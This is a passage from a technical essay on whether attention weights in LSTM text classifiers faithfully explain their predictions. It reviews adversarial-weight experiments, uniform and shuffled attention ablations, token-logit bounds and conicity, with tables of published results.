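$$\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}[\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat{y}(x, \hat{\alpha})] \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every } i$$

The first sum increases with the distance from the model's own weights, and the second with the distance between the alternatives, so that the search does not return the same weights $k$ times. The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes in their probabilities add up to a larger TVD. In practice, Jain and Wallace replaced the limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it and optimised the weights by gradient descent. They then discarded any alternative that exceeded the limit and recorded the largest remaining JSD for each text.

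For many texts this JSD was close to its maximum of 0.69, which means the adversarial weights put nearly all the attention on other positions. Texts with one dominant weight were slightly harder to attack, but Jain and Wallace found successful attacks on such texts in every dataset.

Even the toy model has an adversary. If "film" gets a weight of 0.522, "dull" gets 0.478 and "a" gets 0, the probability of a positive label is still 0.10, but "film" is now the darkest word in the heatmap. The JSD between the original and new weights is only about 0.05 because a three-word text limits how far the weights can change without changing the prediction. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, and different combinations of them can produce the single score that determines a two-class prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore find it unsurprising that the search for an adversary succeeds.

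The limit on TVD also allows larger changes in the output score when a prediction is confident. The film review's probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, and any score below about −3.9 keeps the probability within 0.01 of the original. The toy model is less confident, so its score has to stay between about −2.34 and −2.12. Attention therefore seems to matter less on easy texts partly because change is measured in probabilities, which is also true of the shuffling experiment.

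### From the experiments to "not explanation"

The argument against attention can be set out as follows:

1. If a heatmap explains a prediction, the highlighted words are responsible for it.
2. Two heatmaps that highlight very different words cannot both be right about which words are responsible.
3. If other attention weights give the same prediction from the same hidden states, their heatmap is as good an explanation as the model's own.
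4. For many texts, there are attention weights that highlight very different words and give the same prediction.
5. For these texts, the model's own heatmap therefore has no better claim to be right than a heatmap that contradicts it, and nobody should present it as the explanation.

The experiments support premise 4, and Wiegreffe and Pinter do not deny it. They object to premise 3, which gives the adversary's weights the same standing as the model's own, and to premise 2, which allows only one correct heatmap.

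### Weights that no model produced

A model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the LSTM and the output layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that people took attention for an explanation because the model had learned to attend to certain words. When an experimenter overwrites the weights, they no longer come from that learned computation, so the heatmap that highlights "was" does not describe anything the trained model did. Jain and Wallace also did not show that any single model would produce their alternative weights across a whole dataset.

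Jain and Wallace conceded part of this in a revision of their paper, released after Wiegreffe and Pinter had published their criticism as a blog post. They acknowledged that the model's own attention parameters might make the adversarial weights very unlikely. They also described the purpose of their experiments more narrowly, as measuring how far a particular heatmap uniquely produces an output.

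The objection works well against the per-instance adversary. So many combinations of weights lead to the same score that finding a strange one is little evidence about the weights the model actually produced. The objection is less effective against shuffling. If almost any arrangement of the weights gives the same output for a text, the arrangement made little difference to that output, whether or not a trained model would ever have produced the others. The output layer might behave erratically on context vectors formed with shuffled weights, because it learned from vectors formed with the model's own attention, but this would more naturally cause large changes in the prediction than no change.

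Tutek and Šnajder agree that a prediction that is robust to changes in the attention weights is not necessarily a bad sign, since training is unlikely to arrive at the adversarial weights on its own. But they consider fragile predictions better for interpretation, because fewer alternative heatmaps then give the same prediction.

### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection is that attention provides *an* explanation of a prediction, and finding another explanation does not make the first one false. In one of their examples, an IMDB text praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". One heatmap might highlight "brilliant" and another "moving", but either word could be enough for a positive label.

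Jain and Wallace accept that a text may have more than one plausible explanation. In their revised paper, they acknowledge that the adversary may sometimes find a second good explanation if attention only has to show sufficient evidence for the prediction, not all of it. They think this is acceptable for some uses and a problem for others, and maintain that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations when there are several. For example, a doctor who sees one sufficient reason for a diagnosis might well want to know the others.

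This defence works better for "brilliant" and "moving" than for "waste" and "was", since nobody would call "was" a sufficient reason to dislike a film. However, the adversarial weight falls on the hidden state at "was", which may also carry information about "waste". Both sets of weights might therefore make good use of the hidden states, and the explanation becomes absurd when the heatmap shows the weight as belonging to a word.

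Whether premise 2 holds also depends on the kind of explanation a person wants. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be a plausible story, a rival story does not refute it, and researchers should ask people whether they find it convincing. Jain and Wallace want to know which words were responsible for the prediction, which is a question about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the demand for exclusivity is well defined for that purpose. They agree that if *a model* can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, then attention does not reveal how it gets from words to prediction. Whether training can produce such a model is, for them, an empirical question.

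### How much attention varies between training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter first needed a baseline, because a large JSD is remarkable only if ordinary models differ less from each other. They trained eight more models in the same way, changing only the random seed that sets the initial parameters, and compared their attention with the original model's on every test text.

On SST, the attention weights varied surprisingly little between random seeds, so the much larger divergences from the per-instance adversary stand out. The adversary's large divergences on the negative Diabetes summaries are less impressive because the weights there already varied a lot between seeds.

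The Diabetes result weakens the evidence from the adversary, but it also means that a heatmap of a negative summary depends heavily on the model's random initialisation. The heatmap could still be faithful, because two training runs can produce models that rely on different words, and each model's attention could accurately describe that model. But a hospital that retrains its model should not expect the new heatmaps to resemble the old ones, and a researcher should not read heatmaps as facts about the disease.

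### Training a whole model as the adversary

To meet their own demand for a model that produces the alternative weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary $a$ to imitate the predictions of an ordinary base model $b$ while attending differently. It has the same architecture, and one set of parameters has to work for every text. For each text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

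The first term penalises the adversary for predictions that differ from the base model's. The second, scaled by $\lambda$, rewards it for attention weights that differ. At $\lambda = 0$ the adversary is trained only to match the base model's predictions. The KL divergence is large when the adversary puts weight on positions where the base model puts almost none. It has no upper limit, so Wiegreffe and Pinter report the bounded JSD in their results.

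They trained adversaries with many values of $\lambda$. For each dataset, they highlighted the adversary with the best F1 among those whose attention differed from the base model's by an average JSD above 0.4. The table compares these adversaries with the runs with $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.001$. Each cell gives F1, average TVD and average JSD, in that order.

| Dataset | Base model F1 | λ = 0 | Highlighted adversary | λ = 0.001 |
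|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.779 / 0.012 / 0.098 | 0.775 / 0.015 / 0.409 | 0.690 / 0.051 / 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.936 / 0.008 / 0.056 | 0.942 / 0.017 / 0.481 | 0.938 / 0.030 / 0.576 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 / 0.011 / 0.043 | 0.906 / 0.014 / 0.405 | 0.905 / 0.022 / 0.615 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.816 / 0.032 / 0.075 | 0.823 / 0.036 / 0.514 | 0.815 / 0.038 / 0.623 |

On IMDB, the highlighted adversary had an F1 of 0.906, against the base model's 0.902. Its predictions differed from the base model's by an average of 0.014, hardly more than the 0.011 for a model trained only to copy them, but the average JSD rose from 0.043 to 0.405. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the JSD reached 0.615 and F1 was still 0.905. Choosing the highlighted adversaries by their test-set scores slightly inflates their results, but the neighbouring runs are similar enough that the conclusion is the same.

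The results support Jain and Wallace in that whole models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted TVD against JSD, most curves stayed low at first and rose later, so attention could change a lot before the predictions changed much. They acknowledge that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. SST was the extreme case, where the JSD could grow almost to its maximum with practically no increase in TVD.

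But the per-instance search had made manipulation look easier than it is, an impression Wiegreffe and Pinter call a considerable exaggeration. At a similar JSD, its alternatives changed the predictions much less than the trained adversaries. On the "brilliant and moving performances" text, the per-instance adversary moved all the attention to one arbitrary token, while the trained adversary still gave several tokens weights above 0.1. On Diabetes, the run with $\lambda = 0.001$ lost almost nine points of F1. The runs with $\lambda = 0$ also support attention as an explanation to some extent, because models trained only to copy the predictions ended up with attention close to the original. Ordinary training thus seems to tend to produce certain weights. The adversaries' weights mostly failed when Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to guide a simpler model.

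Other researchers have summarised Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment in opposite ways. Bastings and Filippova cite it as a sign that attention is not always a faithful explanation, while Tutek and Šnajder cite it as a demonstration that training rarely arrives at adversarial weights. Both summaries are accurate. Users cannot be assured that the displayed weights are the only ones compatible with the prediction, at least on these four datasets, but they have some evidence that the weights are not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the result should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for the one true interpretation of a model.

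### Objections to the trained adversary

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment on their own models, using a loss that they write with the JSD instead of the KL divergence. They were enthusiastic at first but ended up unwilling to draw many conclusions from the experiment, for two reasons.

First, the adversary is trained on the base model's predictions rather than the correct labels, so it has to reproduce the base model's mistakes. Tutek and Šnajder believe that this pushes it towards the same patterns in the data, and therefore towards similar attention. A model free to make its own mistakes might have diverged further. This is a fair criticism if the question is how much attention can vary among equally accurate models, and the test probably underestimates that variation. But Jain and Wallace asked whether different weights can accompany *the same prediction*, which requires the adversary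 to copy the mistakes too. The bias also makes the weights more similar, which favours attention as an explanation, so it cannot account for the large divergences.

Tutek and Šnajder's second, more fundamental objection is that the JSD measures how much weight has moved to other positions but ignores which words are there. Shifting all the weight from "brilliant" to either "moving" or "by" would give the maximum JSD, though the first change might reveal a legitimate alternative explanation and the second an absurd one. They argue that nobody can tell the two apart without knowing the acceptable explanations in advance, which these datasets do not record. They propose using human judgement to define the relevant words, but that can measure only plausibility.

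A third difficulty is that the adversary has its own parameters and hidden states, and may have learned to reach the same predictions in a different way. In that case, each model's attention could be faithful to that model, even though the weights differ. The experiment shows that predictions alone do not determine attention. Concluding that the base model's weights are unfaithful also requires assuming that two models with the same predictions rely on the same words, which the experiment does not test.

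The adversaries show that anyone who receives a model from someone else faces a practical risk. Bastings and Filippova note that researchers have since deliberately trained models to display misleading attention.

### Can anyone intervene on attention alone?

The experiments with changed weights all assume that we can learn about causes in a meaningful way by changing attention. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) deny this on philosophical grounds. They use James Woodward's interventionist account of causal explanation, which requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different. The evidence must come from "surgical" interventions, which change one variable while holding the other relevant variables fixed.

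Grimsley and colleagues accept that Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, attempted such interventions, but argue that the attempts failed. Attention comes near the end of a long calculation and depends on everything before it, so the relevant system includes the earlier layers as well as attention. An experimenter who changes the weights holds only some of that system's variables fixed. They regard Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about detached weights as an informal version of this point. They conclude that attention cannot provide causal explanations "by definition", whatever the experiments find.

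Part of their discussion usefully corrects the film-review example. An odd heatmap may still be right, since a model may use a relationship that no human would expect. This weakens any argument that dismisses the adversary's weights because they highlight silly words.

The central argument is much less convincing. Researchers can intervene on a variable even if it has causes. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical image-and-text models, states and applies the standard theory, in which an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes and leaves every later step of the calculation as it was. Jain and Wallace did this when they replaced the attention weights, kept the hidden states and reran the output layer, which isolated the variable more cleanly than most experiments outside a computer do.

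To illustrate a system that does not allow surgical interventions, Grimsley and colleagues draw a network in which one variable affects another only through several intermediate ones. They observe that changing the first variable cannot change the last if all the intermediate ones are held fixed. This is true, but the effect passes through the intermediate variables, so holding them fixed blocks it. By the same standard, a light switch could not explain why a lamp came on, because flipping it also changes the current in the wire. With attention, the context vector lies between the weights and the prediction, so the weights can affect the prediction only by changing that vector.

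Grimsley and colleagues' conclusion would not follow even if surgical intervention on attention were impossible. An experimenter who could not intervene on attention would not know whether it has a causal role, and so could not conclude that it has none. The shuffling results would then provide no evidence for or against attention. Grimsley and colleagues recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead, such as the mathematical proof that nobody can cross all the bridges of Königsberg exactly once. Such explanations may be useful, but a developer could not use them to find out what happens to a prediction when the model attends elsewhere.

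Later researchers have relied more on interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, reviews work in which researchers replace individual activations inside a network and measure the effect on its behaviour. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats Jain and Wallace's alternative heatmaps as a reason to test components directly instead of relying on visual inspection. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment on language models in which researchers redistributed 16–24% of the attention and checked whether behaviour changed in the predicted direction.

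Interventions on attention have two limits. The weights must sum to 1, so an experimenter can't change one weight without changing at least one other. And, as Grimsley and colleagues rightly observe, the variables people want to know about lie outside the attention layer, so changing the weight at "dull", like erasure, tests a hidden state and not the word.

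## When does an LSTM need its attention weights?

If an LSTM can classify a text equally well by averaging its hidden states, we should expect its predictions to change little when the attention weights change. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore checked whether the tasks in the dispute require attention. They trained the same BiLSTM with every weight fixed at $1/T$, so the context vector was the mean of the $T$ hidden states. The LSTM and the output layer could adapt to this during training. The table gives the F1 scores.

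| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Attention helped most on the two medical tasks and hardly at all on the last three. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 posts, so the difference there is roughly three posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and that results on AG News and 20 Newsgroups cannot settle the dispute. They dropped both datasets from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case.

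They aimed this conclusion at Jain and Wallace, whose evidence against attention came partly from these datasets, but it applies equally to evidence in attention's favour. Mohankumar and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between attention and gradients on 20 Newsgroups. If results on this task can't be used as evidence against attention, then neither that correlation nor a sensible-looking heatmap of a news article can be used as evidence for it.

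### What a task needs and what a trained model uses

The uniform baseline compares two separately trained models, so it shows whether *some* LSTM can do the task without attention. But an explanation is about the particular model that made the prediction, which may depend on its attention weights even if another model doesn't need them. In Tutek and Šnajder's test on 20 Newsgroups, shuffling a trained model's attention weights lowered F1 by 14.1 points, although uniform attention barely reduced the performance of Wiegreffe and Pinter's model on the same dataset.

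Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured both kinds of dependence in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. They trained some models with uniform weights from the start. They trained others normally, then replaced the learned weights with uniform ones or shuffled them at test time. The models classified single texts, compared pairs of texts, answered questions and translated from English to German. The table shows the results for bidirectional recurrent networks with additive attention. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for the two translation datasets at the bottom, which use BLEU. Changes are in points.

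| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform from the start | Uniform at test time only | Shuffled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (like SNLI, more varied texts) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
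| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k (image descriptions) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

On IMDB and Yelp, a model trained with uniform weights did almost as well as one trained with attention, but a model trained with attention lost more than six points when it was removed. Part of that loss may come from giving the output layer context vectors unlike those it was trained on, but the IMDB model trained with attention clearly depends on its weights to some extent. On AG News, a model can be trained without attention, and one trained with attention does not need it afterwards. Wiegreffe and Pinter were therefore right to set AG News aside, though their case for setting aside 20 Newsgroups is weaker.

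### One text, two texts and translation

The losses are far larger in the lower part of the table. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this to how the models compute their weights. In a single-text classifier, the score $s_t$ depends only on the hidden state $h_t$, and the resulting weight multiplies that same state. They compare this to a gating unit, a standard component that scales a signal by a number computed from the signal itself. They argue that such weights "cannot be interpreted as attention" and so do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. With two texts, the score also depends on the other text, and in translation it depends on the state of the network that generates the output, so the comparison with a gate no longer holds.

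The description is accurate, except that the softmax makes each weight depend on the other scores too. The conclusion does not follow, because a gate can control what the rest of the network receives, as the forget gate inside an LSTM does when it erases a memory entry. If a gate blocks every hidden state but one, its value is a good guide to which state the model used.

The large losses on text pairs also have a simpler cause. In Vashishth and colleagues' SNLI model, the context vector is a weighted sum of hidden states from the first sentence, the premise. The second sentence, the hypothesis, affects only the attention scores, so uniform weights remove it from the calculation. Accuracy fell to 33.9%, about what guessing among three equally common labels would achieve. A second design, adapted from Rocktäschel and colleagues, fell to the same figure. These results show only that a model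 can't judge whether one sentence follows from another when it has access to just one of them. To test whether it matters which premise words the model attends to, an experimenter would have to give the output layer the hypothesis by another route and then change the weights.

Translation is a better test, because uniform weights still give the network an average of the whole source sentence but don't indicate which part to translate next. Training with uniform weights lowered BLEU from 31.3 to 20.9 on Multi30k. The relative drop was larger on News Commentary, from 12.6 to 3.9. In translation, the weights do roughly what a heatmap suggests and select a place in the source for each output word.

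Vashishth and colleagues go further and claim that the weights correlate with measures of importance on tasks with paired inputs and in translation. They used an erasure test like Serrano and Smith's and found that removing the most heavily weighted state changed the output much more than removing a random one. That test measures the importance of hidden states rather than words. When Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients for individual words, the rank correlations were lower on CNN and bAbI, which are paired tasks, than on most of their classification tasks. A prediction can therefore depend heavily on weights that rank the words poorly by importance.

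They also asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words in a text were relevant to the model's prediction. With the learned weights, the annotators agreed that the words were relevant in 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of bAbI stories. In a separate sample with shuffled weights, the model still classified 84% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 91% in the unshuffled sample. On bAbI, accuracy fell from 98% to 24%. The annotators' judgements measure plausibility, and the fall in accuracy confirms that the bAbI model depends on its weights, but neither result shows whether the highlighted words were the ones that mattered to the prediction.

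### Why Diabetes behaves differently for each class

The four single-text datasets in that comparison did not include the medical ones, where Wiegreffe and Pinter found the greatest need for attention. The Diabetes dataset is a serious problem for the gating argument because its model receives one text and computes its weights in the way that supposedly makes them uninformative, yet its positive predictions depend strongly on them.

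Positive summaries were the main exception in Jain and Wallace's shuffling test. When they searched for alternative weights that left the prediction intact, they found ones very different from the originals for negative summaries, but only fairly similar ones for positive summaries. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries followed the same pattern. On positive summaries, even modest shifts in attention made them much worse at matching the base model's predictions.

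Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are highly reliable signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability drops when the model gives them too little attention. A small calculation shows how this would produce the asymmetry. The output score is the attention-weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would produce on its own. Suppose that in a long summary one telling state would produce a score of 8 and every other state −2. With a weight of 0.6 on the telling state, the score is 0.6 · 8 − 0.4 · 2 = 4, and the probability of diabetes is 0.98. Shuffling the weights will almost certainly move the 0.6 to another state, which lowers the score to near −2 and the probability to about 0.12. In a summary with no telling state, every state would produce −2, so the probability is about 0.12 whatever the weights are.

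If this is right, a heatmap can be informative for one class and nearly meaningless for the other, even in the same model. The model classifies a summary as negative because it found no evidence for the positive class, and highlighting words can't show that evidence is missing. A hospital would have some reason to look at the darkest words in a positive summary, but very little in a negative one.

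Averaging over the whole dataset would hide this difference, and the choice of statistic can hide it too. Jain and Wallace's rank correlation between attention and gradients, measured with Kendall's τ, was actually lower for the positive class than for the negative one, but the ranks of a few decisive tokens barely affect τ in so long a text.

### Do the weights mark useful words?

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether attention weights fall on informative words, which a model's sensitivity to the weights does not show. They used a fixed set of weights for each text to guide Jain and Wallace's simpler averaging model, in both training and testing. This model has no information about a word's neighbours. For "a dull film", the guided model would compute one vector from each word alone and average the three vectors with the LSTM's weights of 0.093, 0.605 and 0.302. Wiegreffe and Pinter reasoned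 that if this model performs well, the weights capture a relationship between the words and the label.

They compared four sources of weights. The self-learned weights come from training the simple model with its own attention as usual. The adversarial weights come from adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$. The scores are F1.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
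| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Self-learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple model performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, though on SST the gain was tiny. With the LSTM's weights, it even outperformed the LSTM with uniform attention on all four tasks. This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary.

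The adversary's weights mostly guided the simple model poorly. On SST and IMDB they were much worse than uniform weights, and a classifier that labelled every text as positive would score 0.67 on either dataset. The exception was Anemia, where the adversary's weights worked as well as the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive examples and to a handful of indicative words in them, which kept the adversary's attention closer to the original. The average JSD was 0.58 on Anemia, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 on the other three datasets. That difference seems too small to explain the result by itself. Bad weights can also do less harm on Anemia, because the simple model scored 0.873 without any guidance.

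Wiegreffe and Pinter write that the weights encode a measure of word importance that is "not model-dependent". This is accurate, but it is also why the result does not show that the weights are faithful to the LSTM. A doctor's underlining of a discharge summary might guide the simple model very well, but it would not show what the LSTM relied on. Likewise, the weights could fall on words that are useful in general while the LSTM used evidence from the surrounding words, carried in the same hidden states.

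Weights can also do poorly on the guide test even when they are faithful to their own model. An adversary may attend to the hidden state at "was" and use information about "waste" stored there. The simple model receives only the word "was" at that position, so it performs badly. This shows that the adversary's heatmap is a poor guide to useful words, but it doesn't show that the adversary ignored the state it attended to.

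High scores also call for some caution, because the LSTM computes its weights from the whole text and they can carry context into a model that is supposed to have none. If the LSTM lowers the weight on "good" whenever "not" comes before it, the simple model benefits from the negation without processing it. This may partly explain why the guided model matched the full LSTM on IMDB, with an F1 of 0.905 against 0.902.

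### Tasks that need context

Whether a task needs attention is a separate question from whether it needs an LSTM. Mohankumar and colleagues compared their ordinary LSTM with a context-free model, which also has attention but processes each word separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ten of their datasets.

| Dataset | LSTM | Context-free model |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.3 |
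| Amazon | 93.7 | 87.9 |
| Anemia | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 85.4 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| Quora question pairs | 78.7 | 77.8 |
| bAbI 1 | 99.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI 2 | 40.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN | 63.1 | 37.4 |

Context added less than two points on SST, IMDB and Anemia. The gap on bAbI 1 is very large because the task depends on connections between words. To answer "Where is Sandra?", a model has to link "garden" to Sandra and not to Daniel, and the word "garden" alone doesn't contain that link. An LSTM can store the link in the hidden state at "garden", and attention can then select that state.

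This creates a trade-off for anyone who wants to read the weights as word importance. On bAbI 1, the prediction depends heavily on the weights, but the model works only if its hidden states mix information from several words. The weight on "garden" may be an excellent guide to which state the model used, but it doesn't show that the state would be useless without information from "Sandra". SNLI is an easier case because its model also needs its weights, but context adds less than three points of accuracy.

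Where context adds little, a developer can avoid the trade-off by using the context-free model. On IMDB, this would lower accuracy by 1.2 points, and attention agreed much better with gradients in Jain and Wallace's averaging model than in their BiLSTM. On Amazon reviews, it would lower accuracy by almost six points.

### Conditions under which the weights affect the output

Wiegreffe and Pinter had cautioned against a "one-size-fits-all stance" in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), and urged researchers to test each task setting for themselves. By 2023, a member of each side agreed that the answer depends on the dataset and the model, as Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe (2023) put it in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*

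Changing the attention weights can change the output only if the hidden states would produce different scores on their own. In classification, this is most likely when the evidence for a label is confined to a few places in the text. If a film review repeats its verdict in every other sentence, many hidden states carry that verdict, and it hardly matters which of them receive the weight.

Evidence concentrated in a few states is harder to use without attention when the text is long. In an average Diabetes summary, uniform weights give a single state that holds the evidence only about 0.05% of the total weight. An LSTM trained with uniform weights may partly compensate by carrying the evidence forward into many other states, which would explain why its F1 on Diabetes fell no further than 0.706. However, length alone does not make attention more necessary. 20 Newsgroups posts are six times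 as long as SST sentences, but uniform weights lowered performance by about the same amount on both.

The weights matter most when the same hidden states have to support different outputs. In a question-answering model that encodes the passage separately from the question, the passage produces the same states whether the question is about Sandra or Daniel, so only the weights can make the answers differ. The same thing happens within a single sentence in translation, where the model has to produce a different word from the same source states at each step.

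Even when a task meets these conditions, the model's attention weights can be uninformative, because training may leave the hidden states so similar that it matters little which ones the model attends to.

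## Why can attention weights and word importance come apart in an LSTM?

People who read an attention heatmap assume that a large weight means the hidden state at that position mattered to the prediction, and that the state mattered because of the word at that position. Either assumption can fail without the other. The prediction may hardly depend on which states the model attends to, or it may depend heavily on a state whose content comes from a different word.

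### Token logits

Tutek and Šnajder show how to split a prediction into one part for each hidden state. Their models, like most in the dispute, have a linear output layer, which multiplies the context vector by trained weights $\theta$ and adds a constant $b$. The result is the logit $z$, the score that $\sigma$ turns into a probability. Because the attention weights sum to 1, $b$ can move inside the sum:

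$$z = \theta\cdot\sum_{t}\alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_{t}\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t + b) = \sum_{t}\alpha_t z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the token logit, the score the output layer would give if all the attention were on state $t$. The model's logit is therefore the attention-weighted average of the token logits. With more than two classes, the same holds for each class.

In the toy model, where $b = 0$, the token logits are −0.2 for "a", −2.8 for "dull" and −1.7 for "film". The weights 0.093, 0.605 and 0.302 give a weighted average of about −2.23, as before. The state at "dull" contributes 0.605 · (−2.8) = −1.69 of that.

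A heatmap shows $\alpha_t$, but a state's contribution is $\alpha_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is its token logit. The token logit may be large, close to zero or opposite in sign to the prediction. This also helps explain why Serrano and Smith got better results when they multiplied attention by gradients. In a two-class model with $b = 0$, the derivative of the probability with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $\hat{y}(1-\hat{y})\,z_t$. The first two factors are the same for every state, so ranking states by gradient is the same as ranking them by token logit, and ranking them by weight times gradient is the same as ranking them by contribution.

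Researchers still leave out token logits when they interpret attention. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) describes the context vector as emphasising the most informative tokens without considering their logits, which would be easy to compute because the model has a single fully connected output layer. The printed attention formula also passes each score through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large as another. In a review of 100 tokens, one state could receive at most about 7% of the attention. Whether that is enough to emphasise a token depends on how much its logit differs from the others.

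### How far new weights can move a prediction

Suppose an experimenter replaces the weights $\alpha$ with other weights $\beta$ and keeps the hidden states fixed. The logit changes by $\sum_t(\beta_t - \alpha_t)z_t$. Some positions gain weight and others lose the same total amount, which is the TVD between the two sets of weights. The logit changes most if all of this weight moves from the state with the lowest token logit to the state with the highest, or the other way round. Hence

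$$|z(\beta) - z(\alpha)| \le \left(\max_t z_t - \min_t z_t\right)\cdot \text{TVD}(\alpha, \beta)$$

The TVD is at most 1, so no change of weights can move the logit by more than the range of the token logits.

Suppose two models give the four words of a text the same attention weights, (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80). In both models, swapping the first and last weights gives a TVD of 0.75 and a JSD of 0.40 between the original and swapped weights.

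| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Token logits | −2.0, −2.2, −1.9, −2.4 | 0.1, 0.0, −0.1, −2.9 |
| Range of token logits | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Largest change the bound allows | 0.375 | 2.25 |
| Actual change in the logit | 0.30 | 2.25 |
| Probability before the swap | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Probability after the swap | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The two models have identical attention heatmaps and nearly identical predictions. In model B, the last state supplies almost the whole logit, so removing its attention weight moves the predicted probability to about 0.5. In model A, moving that weight to any other state would give nearly the same prediction.

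When Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights in their film-review example, they counted the prediction as unchanged if the logit was below about −3.9. If every token logit in the review was below −3.9, any set of weights would have met that condition, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member.

The identity also relates shuffling the weights to making them uniform. Each state receives $1/T$ of the attention on average over all possible orders of the weights, so the average logit after shuffling equals the logit under uniform weights. This is probably why Vashishth and colleagues measured similar losses from the two changes on most of their datasets.

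Tutek and Šnajder checked how similar the token logits are in trained BiLSTMs. They turned each token logit into a probability and, for correctly classified texts, averaged the probability of the predicted label over the tokens. A state with no evidence for either label would give 0.5. With additive attention, the average was 0.89 on AG News, 0.81 on 20 Newsgroups, 0.71 on SST, 0.63 on IMDB and 0.57 on Anemia. In an SST sentence they plotted, most tokens had nearly the same probability as the final prediction.

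On AG News, then, a typical state could replace the attended one without much loss. Averages close to 0.5 are harder to interpret because they can come from states that are all nearly neutral or from strong states on both sides. The range of the token logits would be very different in the two cases. On Diabetes, by contrast with AG News, every change Tutek and Šnajder made to the attention weights reduced F1 to 0, so the model no longer identified a single positive summary.

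### Hidden states that point the same way

Mohankumar and colleagues look for the cause in the directions of the hidden states. They use conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean state $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t$$

A conicity of 1 means all the states point in the same direction. If the states lie in a narrow cone, so does every weighted average of them. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that very different weights would then give similar context vectors, and so similar predictions.

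They compared the conicity of ordinary LSTMs with that of vectors pointing in random directions. Random vectors have a conicity above zero because each vector is compared with a mean that includes it. For $T$ perpendicular vectors of equal length, conicity is exactly $1/\sqrt{T}$, so shorter texts have a higher baseline.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.13 |
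| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| bAbI 3 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

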